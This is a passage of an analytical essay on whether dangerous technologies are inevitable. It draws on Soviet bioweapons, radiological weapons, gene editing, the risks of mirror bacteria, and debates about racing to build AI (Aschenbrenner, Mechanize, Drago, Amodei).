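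Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their 2012 history of the Soviet programme that these stories may have led to a huge expansion of Soviet work on anthrax, according to the Bangor Daily News article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg said his interviews with former officials and senior scientists had convinced him that the disinformation did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. Both views can be true if the stories influenced how much anthrax the Soviet Union made but not whether it broke the treaty. Leitenberg also notes that the disinformation never appears in the Central Committee papers he obtained, but this is weak evidence because the papers date from 1986 to 1992 and the decision was made in 1971.

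Many scientists in the programme did think the Americans were cheating. Ken Alibek, deputy head of Biopreparat, later recalled believing it until December 1991, when he toured the former American sites and found no weapons work. But Zilinskas explains that even Biopreparat's managers did not have the clearance to learn how the leadership made its decisions. So Alibek's belief is better evidence of what the staff were told than of why the programme existed. Soviet intelligence never found a secret American programme, but without inspections, a suspicious official in Moscow could conclude that the Americans had simply hidden it well.

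The Soviet programme's decline began in October 1989, when the director of one of its institutes defected to Britain. American and British leaders and diplomats pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister to close the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992 and promised to end it, but left the officers who had run it in their posts. Talks about access to the military laboratories broke down in 1996. Three of these laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014, when Leitenberg wrote that nobody outside knew whether they were continuing offensive work.

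Determinists can point out that American restraint did not rid the world of biological weapons, or even slow the Soviet programme as far as anyone can tell. Their critics can reply that a great power gave up a working weapon and did not go back to it, even after learning that its main rival had cheated for twenty years. The Soviet programme also weakens the objection that Nixon gave up only useless weapons, because another nuclear power examined the same kind of weapon and thought it worth dozens of institutes and the risk of lying about it.

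The United States also seems to have lost little by giving up the weapons. Its other weapons were enough to deter the Soviet Union, and York made the same argument about the hydrogen bomb. This argument for restraint is weaker for a country without a nuclear arsenal.

### Radiological weapons, giant bombs and atomic aircraft

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. In May 1941, the same spring that Chadwick came to think the atomic bomb was inevitable, the American government's Uranium Committee listed three military uses of fission, starting with radioactive material dropped from aircraft. The other two were explosive bombs and power for submarines and other ships. That month, a science fiction magazine printed a Robert Heinlein story about a war fought with radioactive dust, an idea the magazine's editor had given him. An informed observer in 1941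 might have thought radiological weapons at least as inevitable as the atomic bomb.

According to the Lowy Institute, five countries pursued radiological weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, Egypt and Iraq. Meyer, Bidgood and Potter's comparison of the American and Soviet programmes, *Death Dust*, found that both countries developed, tested and then abandoned the weapons. In an interview with Kaplan, also published as *Death Dust*, the three said that the weapons were hard to make and to keep in usable condition, and that they looked less and less useful beside chemical and nuclear ones. The American programme had no production plants of its own because the government gave priority to plutonium. The Soviet programme had lost its powerful supporters by 1958, and it faded. In *Death dust*, a review of the researchers' later book, Akhtar (2024) adds that infighting between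 government organisations also held the weapons back.

American intelligence knew little about the Soviet work, and the three researchers think this made officials in Washington, who doubted that radioactive dust was worth much, less inclined to invest in their own. In 1939 and 1940, ignorance of what Germany was doing had the opposite effect, because scientists who already believed that a bomb would be decisive took the lack of news as a reason to hurry. Uncertainty about a rival can therefore start a race or help to prevent one, depending on how valuable people think the weapon is.

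No treaty had any part in the outcome. The United States and the Soviet Union later tried to agree on a convention against radiological weapons at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, but failed. Meyer and his colleagues know of no country that has such weapons today, although they worry about Russia's interest in nuclear weapons designed to maximize contamination. The case counts against Chadwick's third premise, that somebody will judge a weapon worth the cost, because several states got as far as testing radiological weapons and none thought them worth putting into service. It is much weaker evidence on whether governments can resist a weapon they badly want.

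Edward Teller's proposal for a 10-gigaton bomb is even weaker evidence. The bomb would have released as much energy as 10 billion tons of TNT, about 670,000 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb and a thousand times that of the Mike test. But it would have destroyed only about a hundred times the area that Mike could. When Teller's laboratory presented the idea in 1954, Rabi, who by then chaired the General Advisory Committee, thought it was an advertising stunt.

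The nuclear-powered aircraft had more serious backing. The American armed forces wanted a bomber that could stay in the air for days, and the government spent about a billion dollars on the project before Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. Shielding the crew from the reactor made the aircraft very heavy, and a crash would have scattered radioactive material. By then, long-range missiles could do the bomber's job better.

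### Maas's list of paths not taken

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, has collected about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed a technology, held back from it or abandoned it after developing it, a project he presented in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Some are long delays. Weavers used looms for five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, because nobody had thought of it. In England, investors stayed away from mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Maas also attributes delays to cultural tastes, government bans, rivalries between officials and earlier choices that drew money and attention elsewhere.

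Maas's other cases are technologies that somebody proposed or started and then dropped, for reasons including cost, fear of accidents, treaties, public pressure and political intrigue. A Soviet committee, for example, stopped work on an early computer network that might have become a Soviet internet. The cases also include most of the nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began. Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than people at the time often predicted, or than one would expect if states simply followed their interests.

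He also thinks any such list is too short. People remember new weapons and broken treaties, but weapons that nobody built are mentioned only in footnotes, if at all. Some proposals left no public record. Others did, but historians assume the government dropped them because the technology would never have worked. Scholars in other fields have noticed similar gaps. *Technologies in Decline*, a collection of studies of how technologies disappear, criticizes an "innovation bias" towards technologies on the rise. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) finds that research on responsible AI has paid little attention to systems that developers abandoned before release or never began.

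Maas is very likely right that people forget abandoned technologies. But his list, like the lists of simultaneous discoveries that Clancy criticized, shows that restraint happens but not how often. Secrecy can also make restraint look more common than it is. Between 1972 and 1992, a careful researcher might have listed the Soviet Union among the countries that had given up biological weapons, when it was still developing them in secret. Maas says that many of his cases need much more analysis.

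Many of the technologies listed may also have been simply unattractive. Maas attributes the decline of the electric car in the early twentieth century to a feeling that petrol cars were more masculine and better suited to touring. Gietelink Oldenziel, responding to his essay, found this deeply implausible. Batteries stored far too little energy to compete with petrol, and they have improved several times over only in recent decades. Taste may have mattered at the margin, but an engineer who considered only the batteries would have made much the same forecast.

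*Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by the research group AI Impacts, uses a stricter definition. It counts a technology as a resisted temptation only if decision-makers had a strong incentive to pursue it, but this was outweighed by concern about harms that would not soon fall on them, such as risks to distant people. The group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* examines three cases. One is geoengineering, here meaning cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. AI Impacts estimates that this could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most of the research. The others are nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Social norms backed by regulation were a strong deterrent in these cases.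 Keeping a technology out of use also slowed its development, since engineers had fewer chances to make it cheaper and safer.

AI Impacts's biggest reason to doubt even these cases is that, although the benefits to society are large, it is unclear how much any company or government could have collected. A vaccine maker that finished a month earlier would have saved many lives but would not necessarily have earned much more. If no decision-maker stood to gain much, nobody had to resist a strong temptation. Weapons are different because the government that pays for a weapon also expects to gain the advantage.

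Another objection is that many of Maas's examples are decisions by one or two countries, and a country that stops may only fall behind while others carry on. Nuclear power became much harder to build in Italy than in France. The United States cancelled a nuclear-powered cruise missile in 1964, and Russia announced one in 2018. To show that a technology arrived later worldwide, one has to look at everyone who could have built it.

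### Four questions to ask of any case

These objections suggest four questions to ask about any claimed case of restraint. Was the technology feasible? Did somebody with the means to build it want it? Did all the capable states stop? Did the restraint last? The table applies these questions to the weapons in this section, and to American weather control and South Africa's nuclear weapons.

| Case | Feasible? | Wanted? | Did all capable states stop? | Did the stop last? |
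|---|---|---|---|---|
| American biological weapons | Yes | Yes, but less than chemical or nuclear weapons | No, the Soviet Union expanded its programme | Yes, in the United States |
| Radiological weapons | Partly; states tested them but struggled to make and store them | At first, then less and less | Apparently, though at different times | So far |
| Teller's 10-gigaton bomb | Probably | By hardly anyone except Teller's laboratory | Yes | Yes |
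| Nuclear-powered aircraft | Doubtful | Yes, until missiles replaced it | Yes | Yes for aircraft, but not for missiles |
| American weather control | Partly | Yes | No | Only in part |
| South Africa's nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes, until about 1989 | No | Yes, in South Africa |

Weather control shows why the last question is needed. After a public outcry, the American government cut its funding for cloud seeding, which is meant to produce rain. By 2000 it was spending barely a million dollars a year. But Maastricht University's *Pulling the plug on a technology* reports that the cuts had little effect on small projects to prevent drought, so the practice survived without federal money.

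The second question is the hardest to answer fairly. If a government gives up a weapon, a determinist can always say that it cannot have wanted the weapon very much. This argument rules out restraint by definition, just as Merton's forestalled multiples ruled out single discoveries. A fairer test is to look at evidence from before the decision, such as money spent and requests from the armed forces, and at whether other countries in a similar position kept pursuing the weapon. American biological weapons pass this test, and radiological weapons mostly do not.

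None of the six cases gets a clear yes to all four questions. How much that matters depends on the claim being tested. One country that stopped and did not start again is enough to refute the view that a government always builds what it can and wants to build, and the United States and South Africa both qualify. Refuting the inevitability argument would require a weapon that several states could have built and badly wanted, but that none of them built. Such a case would be hard to recognise, because the best proof that a weapon is feasible and attractive is that somebody has built it. The difficulty is greatest for something nobody has made yet, such as mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules.

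## Gene editing and mirror bacteria: when researchers ask one another to stop

Biologists have several times asked one another to postpone or abandon research that many of them wanted to do. No government was racing a rival when they asked. Curiosity, reputation and sometimes money drew people to the work. These cases therefore test whether Chadwick's third premise, that somebody will judge a dangerous technology worth developing, holds without the fear of an enemy that drove the bomb programmes.

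### The pause of 1974

In the early 1970s biochemists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another, and called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which could cause tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer the experiments that seemed most dangerous.

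As far as anyone knows, everybody complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments, and not to do a few experiments at all. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them within a few years because the feared harms had not appeared. By 1982 American regulators had approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

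Asilomar is the usual example of scientists governing themselves, but the scientists involved were asking only for a delay. They expected to resume their experiments soon, few laboratories yet had the skill to do them, and most of those laboratories depended on public money. The pause also did not restrain the Soviet biological weapons programme, which was secretly taking up genetic engineering in the same years.

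### Heritable gene editing

CRISPR, a tool for altering DNA at a chosen place, made gene editing cheap and fairly easy after 2012. Editing a patient's blood cells affects only the patient, but changes to an embryo can pass to all its descendants. In March 2015 Berg, the biologist David Baltimore (another of the Asilomar organisers), the CRISPR pioneer Jennifer Doudna and others wrote in *Science* that scientists should not attempt heritable changes in patients while societies discussed the matter. An international summit in Washington that December concluded that it would be irresponsible to go ahead until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed. The US National Academies were more permissive in 2017, reporting that clinical trials might one day be acceptable under strict conditions.

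In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Their father had HIV, but doctors already had a safe way to keep him from passing it on. The edits did not match the natural mutation that gives some people resistance, and He could not be sure that every cell carried them. Several scientists abroad had known of his plans, and some had advised against them, but none had spoken out publicly. A third child was born in 2019. That December a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him three million yuan. He was released in 2022.

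This case supports the inevitability argument. Many laboratories could have done what He Jiankui did, and one ambitious man was enough to break the norm within three years of the Washington summit. Later events support the argument less. In 2019 a Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said he wanted to edit embryos too, but Russian health officials called it premature, and he is not known to have started a pregnancy. A 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. China made this a crime in 2021. By the end of 2025 nobody had announced another birth from an edited embryo.

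Scientists still disagree about whether to call for a moratorium on heritable gene editing. In March 2019 eighteen researchers and ethicists from seven countries proposed one of perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself. Doudna objected that a moratorium offered no path to responsible use. In May 2025 three professional organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium.

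By then, however, investors were funding companies that wanted to edit embryos. Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe, and said it would not attempt a pregnancy before that. Another American start-up launched that year first called itself the Manhattan Project. The commercial case is weaker than the investment suggests, because most couples who carry an inherited disease can already test their embryos and choose a healthy one. But a company that intends to sell embryo editing, unlike He Jiankui, has a reason to keep looking for a country that allows it.

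### Human cloning

Scientists in Scotland announced the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, Dolly the sheep, in February 1997. Others have since cloned dogs, horses and monkeys, and companies sell clones of people's pets. Dozens of countries ban cloning to produce a child, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning. A few doctors said around 2001 that they would try to clone a person anyway, and in 2002 a company linked to a religious sect claimed to have produced a cloned baby but never offered proof. Nobody is known to have cloned a person.

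Human cloning is notorious, but it has gone unused in the almost thirty years since Dolly the sheep. The bans probably helped, but there was little reason to clone people anyway. Cloning cures no disease, infertile couples have other ways to have a child, and many cloned animals die before or soon after birth.

### What mirror bacteria would be

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands, a property chemists call chirality. Proteins in nature consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, while DNA and RNA contain right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. Nobody has made one, and one could not evolve from existing life in small steps, because all the molecules would have to change at once.

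Mirror molecules, by contrast, already exist, and they are attractive as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Some scientists hoped to build whole mirror cells, partly to make such drugs and partly out of curiosity. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the 2012 book *Regenesis*, by the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis, presented mirror life as naturally contained because it would hardly interact with other living things. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave three million dollars to a project to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells".

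### The warning of December 2024

Thirty-eight scientists, including Church, then argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* with a 299-page technical report, that this isolation was the danger. They reasoned that an immune system recognises a microbe largely by the shape of its molecules, and often fails to recognise reversed ones. In experiments, mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that immune cells display to one another, and they do not reliably trigger antibodies. Small numbers of ordinary bacteria regularly get through the skin and gut, and the body clears them, but mirror bacteria that got through might multiply.

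Outside the body, the viruses and many of the predators that limit ordinary bacteria would have similar trouble attacking mirror ones. The paper therefore could not rule out a mirror bacterium that spread through many ecosystems and caused lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Drugs might protect some people, but nobody could treat whole forests and oceans. A mirror bacterium could also escape in a laboratory accident. Scientists could make the first one dependent on a nutrient that only they supplied, but others could copy the method without that safeguard.

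The benefits looked small, because chemists can make mirror molecules without mirror organisms. In the terms used earlier for nuclear weapons, the value V of success is low for almost anyone considering the project, and the possible harm is enormous. The paper concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed them to be safe, that funders should not fund attempts, and that governments should prevent the production of a few key precursors. It recommended no new restrictions on other mirror molecules.

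Several signatories were giving up their own ambitions. According to Asimov Press, they included the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, who had once hoped to help create mirror life, and recipients of the 2019 grant also contributed. Most of the group had begun as sceptics about the danger. The signatories had prestige and funding to lose, so their warning is better evidence of sincerity than one from outsiders would have been. It shows less clearly that they are right, and Asimov Press notes that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the technical report.

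### How far off?

Adamala and colleagues thought the capability was probably at least a decade away and would need large investments and major advances. Two of them, writing for Think Global Health, estimated 10 to 30 years. *The story of mirror life* (2025) quotes Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who also signed, as saying that it is "probably quite some ways off". It gives estimates from 10 to 50 years, depending on how many steps prove difficult.

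The British government's chief scientific adviser held a meeting on the subject in January 2025. According to the notes in the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), there was some consensus that mirror organisms were at least decades away, although nobody could rule out a breakthrough. Two of the *Science* signatories took part, so "at least a decade" and "at least decades" may differ partly in emphasis.

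Zhu (2025), a comment in *Nature* by the chemist Ting Zhu, gives the most detailed argument that mirror bacteria are a long way off. His group in China has worked on mirror molecules for years, and it took nearly four years to make one large piece of mirror protein. A living cell has hundreds to thousands of components, many of which nobody has yet characterised. Researchers cannot even assemble an ordinary self-replicating cell from natural parts.

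### Objections to the warning

Some scientists doubt that mirror bacteria would be as dangerous as the *Science* paper suggests. A mirror bacterium could not use many of the nutrients around it. Participants at the British meeting noted that mismatched molecules might also stop it from harming its host in some of the usual ways. They added that nobody knows how far this would offset its ability to escape the immune system. Zhu points out that the complex sugars on a bacterium's surface are less uniform in their handedness than proteins or DNA, so the body might react more strongly to a whole mirror bacterium than to a mirror protein.

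Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, give some evidence for partial immunity. Some natural bacteria have capsules containing right-handed amino acids, and animals can make antibodies against them. But the immune system would probably lack one of its main ways of strengthening that response, and they do not think anyone should rely on what remains. They also raise the possibility that mirror microbes already exist unnoticed, though they know of no evidence for it. In that case, other life may be able to cope with them. They conclude that the risks of making mirror organisms far outweigh the benefits.

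That conclusion seems right even for someone who thinks the worst outcome unlikely. These objections are reasons to think a catastrophe less probable, but they don't show that the risk is negligible, and there is little benefit to weigh against that risk.

The objection that limits would come too soon or reach too far is stronger. Zhu compares such limits to banning alternating current long before anyone had electrified a city. He argues that if science had to stop for every danger this remote, precautionary rules would be warranted across biotechnology, chemistry, physics and computer science. He would let research continue and set a checkpoint at the first assembly of an ordinary self-replicating cell, which should leave enough time to legislate. He says some specialists in synthetic biology and biosecurity also think it is too early to halt current work on mirror molecules.

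Zhu works on mirror molecules, so he has both expertise and a stake in the outcome. He is partly arguing against a ban that the *Science* paper did not propose, since it did not seek to restrict most work on mirror molecules. The real dispute is over work that falls between making a drug molecule and making a living cell. The WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) reports that some scientists consider the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the cell's machinery for making proteins, a red line. Zhu's group has been trying to make a simplified one since 2016, and he thinks it would greatly speed up drug discovery.

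Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025), in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, propose a middle course in which researchers stop at agreed points and decide whether the next work comes too close to a mirror organism. Two of the five had signed the *Science* paper. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, a reply in *Issues in Science and Technology*, calls this an excellent procedure for legitimate researchers but says it overlooks people who would build a mirror organism to cause harm.

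### What funders and governments have done

Specialists have met repeatedly since the warning. In February 2025, 96 participants in a conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the original Asilomar meeting signed a statement against creating mirror life. Conferences followed in Paris and Manchester and at the US National Academies. *Mirror life at the crossroads* also describes symposia held by Japanese researchers in the field. Around the time of the Manchester meeting, John Glass, a synthetic biologist who signed the warning, said that "pretty much everybody agrees" mirror life would be a bad thing, according to Smithsonian Magazine (2025).

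Funders moved faster than legislators. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several funders in the United States have said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life, while Britain's main public funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. According to United Nations University, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board has called for "clear 'red lines'" and perhaps a dedicated global forum. In February 2026 a Chinese arms control association and the American Nuclear Threat Initiative jointly declared that mirror life should never be created, though neither speaks for its government.

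The strongest official step so far came in July 2026, when the US government published a policy against high-risk life-sciences research. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, quotes a footnote that includes the "creation of mirror organisms" in the prohibited work. The policy works through federal funding. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) lists penalties including the loss of grants and up to five years of ineligibility. A privately funded laboratory that wanted no federal grants would have much less to fear.

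Three days later RAND, a research institute, published *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026), which aims to stop anyone from creating mirror life. It rejects the kind of gradual regulation that Zhu prefers. According to Homeland Security News Wire's summary of the same title, there are few reliable early signs that somebody is close to succeeding, and containment may become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. RAND therefore recommends working openly with China from the start, because secrecy would be futile and would make each side suspect the other.

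### Compared with Chadwick in 1941

In both 1941 and 2024, a few specialists recognized a danger that most of their profession had not considered. Chadwick could tell hardly anyone. Wartime secrecy kept him from warning physicists in other countries, and he thought some of them would build the bomb whatever he did. Adamala and her colleagues made their warning public and asked other laboratories to stop, as they had done themselves.

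Publishing a warning also carries a risk. Szilard wanted physicists to withhold results that might help Hitler, and a paper explaining why mirror bacteria could be lethal might interest someone who wants to kill many people. But little was still secret, since Louis Pasteur had suggested a mirror-image living world in 1860 and scientists had discussed the risks for more than thirty years. The new paper mainly added a careful account of the danger, which is what well-meaning researchers most need.

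The incentives are also different. British scientists in 1940 thought that a country with the bomb could deter an enemy that had one, so a German programme was a reason to start their own. A mirror bacterium would threaten the country that made it as much as any other, and would give no protection against another country's. If governments accept this, fear of a rival should lead them to shared monitoring rather than a race. RAND warns that some may not accept it, and may expect to be able to control such an organism and use it as a weapon.

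A shared and published assessment could matter a good deal. Suppose that ten laboratories become able to build a mirror bacterium, and that each independently has a 1% chance in any year of deciding to do it. The chance that none of them does so in twenty years is

0.99^(10 × 20) ≈ 13%.

Now suppose that all ten refrain because they accept the same evidence, and that in any year there is a 1% chance that they stop accepting it. The chance becomes

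0.99^20 ≈ 82%.

Each laboratory is as reliable as it was before the warning. The warning helps most if it gives everyone the same reason to hold back. It helps much less against someone who never shared that reason, like He Jiankui in gene editing.

### Why it is too early to call this a success

Mirror bacteria are not yet feasible, so the researchers who gave them up were abandoning a distant ambition, which is far easier than giving up an experiment they could do next month. The appeals over embryo editing also seemed to be working until somebody with the means ignored them. Mirror drugs may become valuable enough for companies to want a cheaper way of making them, and legitimate research will meanwhile make the bacteria's components easier to produce.

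It is also not certain that everyone has stopped. At the beginning of 2026 no researcher was known to be pursuing mirror life, but according to Homeland Security News Wire's summary of the RAND report, some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell. That may refer to plans the laboratories have since dropped. No inspectors are checking, and a secret project would look much like ordinary drug research from outside.

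Even if no one builds a mirror bacterium for decades, the reason might be that the task was too hard, not that researchers held back. Their restraint will be tested more clearly if scientists learn to build an ordinary living cell from its parts. Building a mirror version would then be much more realistic, and researchers would have to keep choosing not to do it.

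## The argument as it is made about AI, and the replies

The biologists who warned about mirror bacteria hoped that evidence of the danger would persuade every capable laboratory to hold back. Many people who build advanced AI also consider it dangerous, but they expect others to build it whatever they do. Some compare AI with the atomic bomb, and one of the best-known essays on the subject uses Chadwick's words.

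### Chadwick's words in an essay on AI

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the most capable people, would exist before the end of the decade. The last chapter, *Parting Thoughts*, opens with Chadwick's recollection of the spring of 1941. The quotation keeps Chadwick's sentences about other people and other countries, which explain why he thought the bomb was inevitable, as well as his mention of sleeping pills.

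Aschenbrenner's caption is less accurate. He says that Chadwick wrote a British report in 1941 declaring the bomb inevitable, and that this report finally set the Manhattan Project going. The MAUD report was the work of a committee, and its main finding was that a uranium bomb was feasible, not that governments would inevitably build one. Its remarks about other physicists and other nations come close to the inevitability argument, but they were secondary. The report was also only one of the things that persuaded Washington.

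Aschenbrenner calls his position "AGI realism". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. He thinks superintelligence is a matter of national security, and that the United States must build it first and take seriously the risk of losing control of it. He rules out simply pausing, because he believes liberty would not survive if China's leader, Xi Jinping, got AGI first.

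This advice to build first does not follow from Chadwick's premises alone. It follows only if an American programme would not also speed up a Chinese one. Aschenbrenner worries mainly that this would happen through theft, and wants AI companies to guard their secrets much better. But a government can also speed up its work out of alarm, as the Soviet government did in 1948 when it misread a spy's report on the hydrogen bomb.

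He does not think the outcome is predetermined. He writes that the fate of the world rests on perhaps a few hundred people, and that he almost certainly has important parts of the story wrong. He also says that a heavily leveraged bet on Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has gone well since early 2023.

### Is the order of technologies fixed?

The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, make a much more determinist case. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that the choice between AI agents that do entire jobs by themselves and tools that help people do theirs is a false one. In their view, somebody will build the agents because they will be so useful, and the only real decision is whether to speed up their development or wait for others to start.

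Barnett and colleagues first argue that people discover the "tech tree", the order in which technologies depend on earlier ones, rather than design it. They begin with cases of independent discovery. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of making aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. For AI, Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained the model about two years later and released it in 2023.

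Clancy's objection to lists of multiples applies to the first two examples, which show that such coincidences happen but not how often. The GPT-4 example is more useful because it shows how long people took to do something after it became possible. But it is a single case, and the maser suggests the opposite, since its components existed for decades before anyone combined them.

Barnett and colleagues' better evidence comes from societies that had no contact with one another. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been developing separately for over 10,000 years. Both had irrigated farming, cities laid out in grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. Vertebrates and octopuses also evolved very similar eyes independently. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

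Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* answers them section by section. The title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. Drago points out that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport, although the Maya built wide, straight roads. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago replies that people could have pushed handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas. He also mentions a Greek astronomical computer from the second century BC, which nobody matched in complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD.

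A determinist can say that wheels and complex machines eventually spread everywhere. Drago calls this unfalsifiable, because any missing technology then counts as one that hasn't arrived yet, and he is right about the claim in that form. His examples also seriously weaken the view that technologies arrive in roughly the same order everywhere. They weaken the inevitability argument much less, because it requires only that someone somewhere eventually builds the technology.

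### Cloning, nuclear power and substitutes

The second step in the Mechanize essay's argument is that people cannot keep a really valuable technology from being developed. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that the decline of nuclear power in the United States and the absence of human clones seem to contradict this. They answer that a country loses little by giving up nuclear power because it can burn coal or gas instead. They argue that a fair test needs a technology that nothing else can replace, and suggest nuclear weapons, which "many countries" built despite international efforts to limit them.

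They concede that cloning looks like a counterexample, but argue that it would take many decades, if not centuries, to give a country a meaningful advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about one generation. They conclude that attempts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, though people may be able to delay or regulate it.

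The point about substitutes is good. It helps explain why Nixon could give up biological weapons while keeping nuclear ones, and why no army now seems to want radiological weapons. The answer on cloning is also reasonable, since few governments would pursue an advantage that takes a century to arrive.

Drago objects that the rule cannot be proved wrong, because its defenders can always say afterwards that a technology nobody developed was not decisive. Merton's treatment of single discoveries had the same weakness. To avoid it, a determinist would have to say in advance which technologies are irresistible. In 1963 nuclear weapons would have been at the top of any such list, yet far fewer countries built them than Kennedy warned. The history of nuclear weapons therefore supports the claim that somebody will build a powerful technology, but it counts against the further claim that any nation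 that declines to build one will quickly fall behind. Germany and Japan became rich without the bomb, although American protection made that much easier.

The essay's other historical examples are about the spread of technologies that already existed. Catholic monarchs failed to control the printing press, Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery from leaving the country, and American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. These examples show how hard it is to contain an invention, which is a different task from persuading everybody not to make it. Even containment has sometimes worked. China kept Europe from learning how to make silk for some six centuries after regular trade began, although European buyers would have profited enormously from the secret.

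Drago also gives cases in which people deliberately changed the order of inventions. Governments subsidised renewable energy for years before it could compete, and the United States reached the Moon long before any market would have paid for the trip. His best example is AI. Google published the design behind modern language models when it might have earned more by keeping it secret, and OpenAI started as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return. Drago thinks such choices brought general intelligence decades closer.

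A determinist can accept all these cases, because people only made something arrive sooner and the world never decided to go without it. But if a few decisions brought AI forward by decades, different decisions could have left it decades away. Barnett and colleagues allow that delay may be possible, so their disagreement with Drago is mostly about whether a delay would be worthwhile.

### Would agents have to replace people?

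Barnett and colleagues use cleaning to illustrate the last step of their argument. A better vacuum cleaner still needs a person in the room, but a manufacturer could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They think the same logic applies to nearly every job, and that companies and countries that insist on human workers will therefore lose to those that don't.

Drago questions whether AI that replaces workers will always be more competitive than AI that helps them. He argues that people who fear for their jobs will pay for tools that keep them useful, and that having many individual customers would let the makers improve those tools quickly. He suggests AI models that learn one person's knowledge and work only for that person, and very powerful systems for narrow fields such as biology. He admits that he cannot guarantee success, and that the market for such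 tools could shrink if too many people lose their incomes first.

If machines become as good as people at everything, Barnett and colleagues probably have the stronger argument about the long run, because using a tool that needs a human operator also means paying that person's wages. But they don't say when the long run begins, and Drago's proposal could still affect who has money and influence for many years before then.

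Barnett and colleagues concede that delay may be possible, so they also need a reason not to delay. They argue that full automation would bring great wealth and medical cures that could dramatically extend billions of lives. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett guessed that wages had about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Mechanize has answered that government support, investments and charity would provide for people. Drago doubts that those in power would keep supporting people whose work they no longer needed. The case against delay depends heavily on this dispute, which has nothing to do with inevitability.

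The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize. Drago thinks this undermines its claim of inevitability, since nobody needs to help the inevitable along. That objection is weak, because people can sensibly hasten something they consider certain. His stronger point is that belief in inevitability helps the company recruit. Drago's essay also promotes his own business, since his company, Workshop Labs, is developing the personal AI models he recommends.

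### Amodei's two positions

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is one of OpenAI's main competitors. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, he argued that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable. If one company held back, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. He thought powerful AI had probably been inevitable since the invention of the transistor. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the essay more valuable for its remedies than for its warnings.

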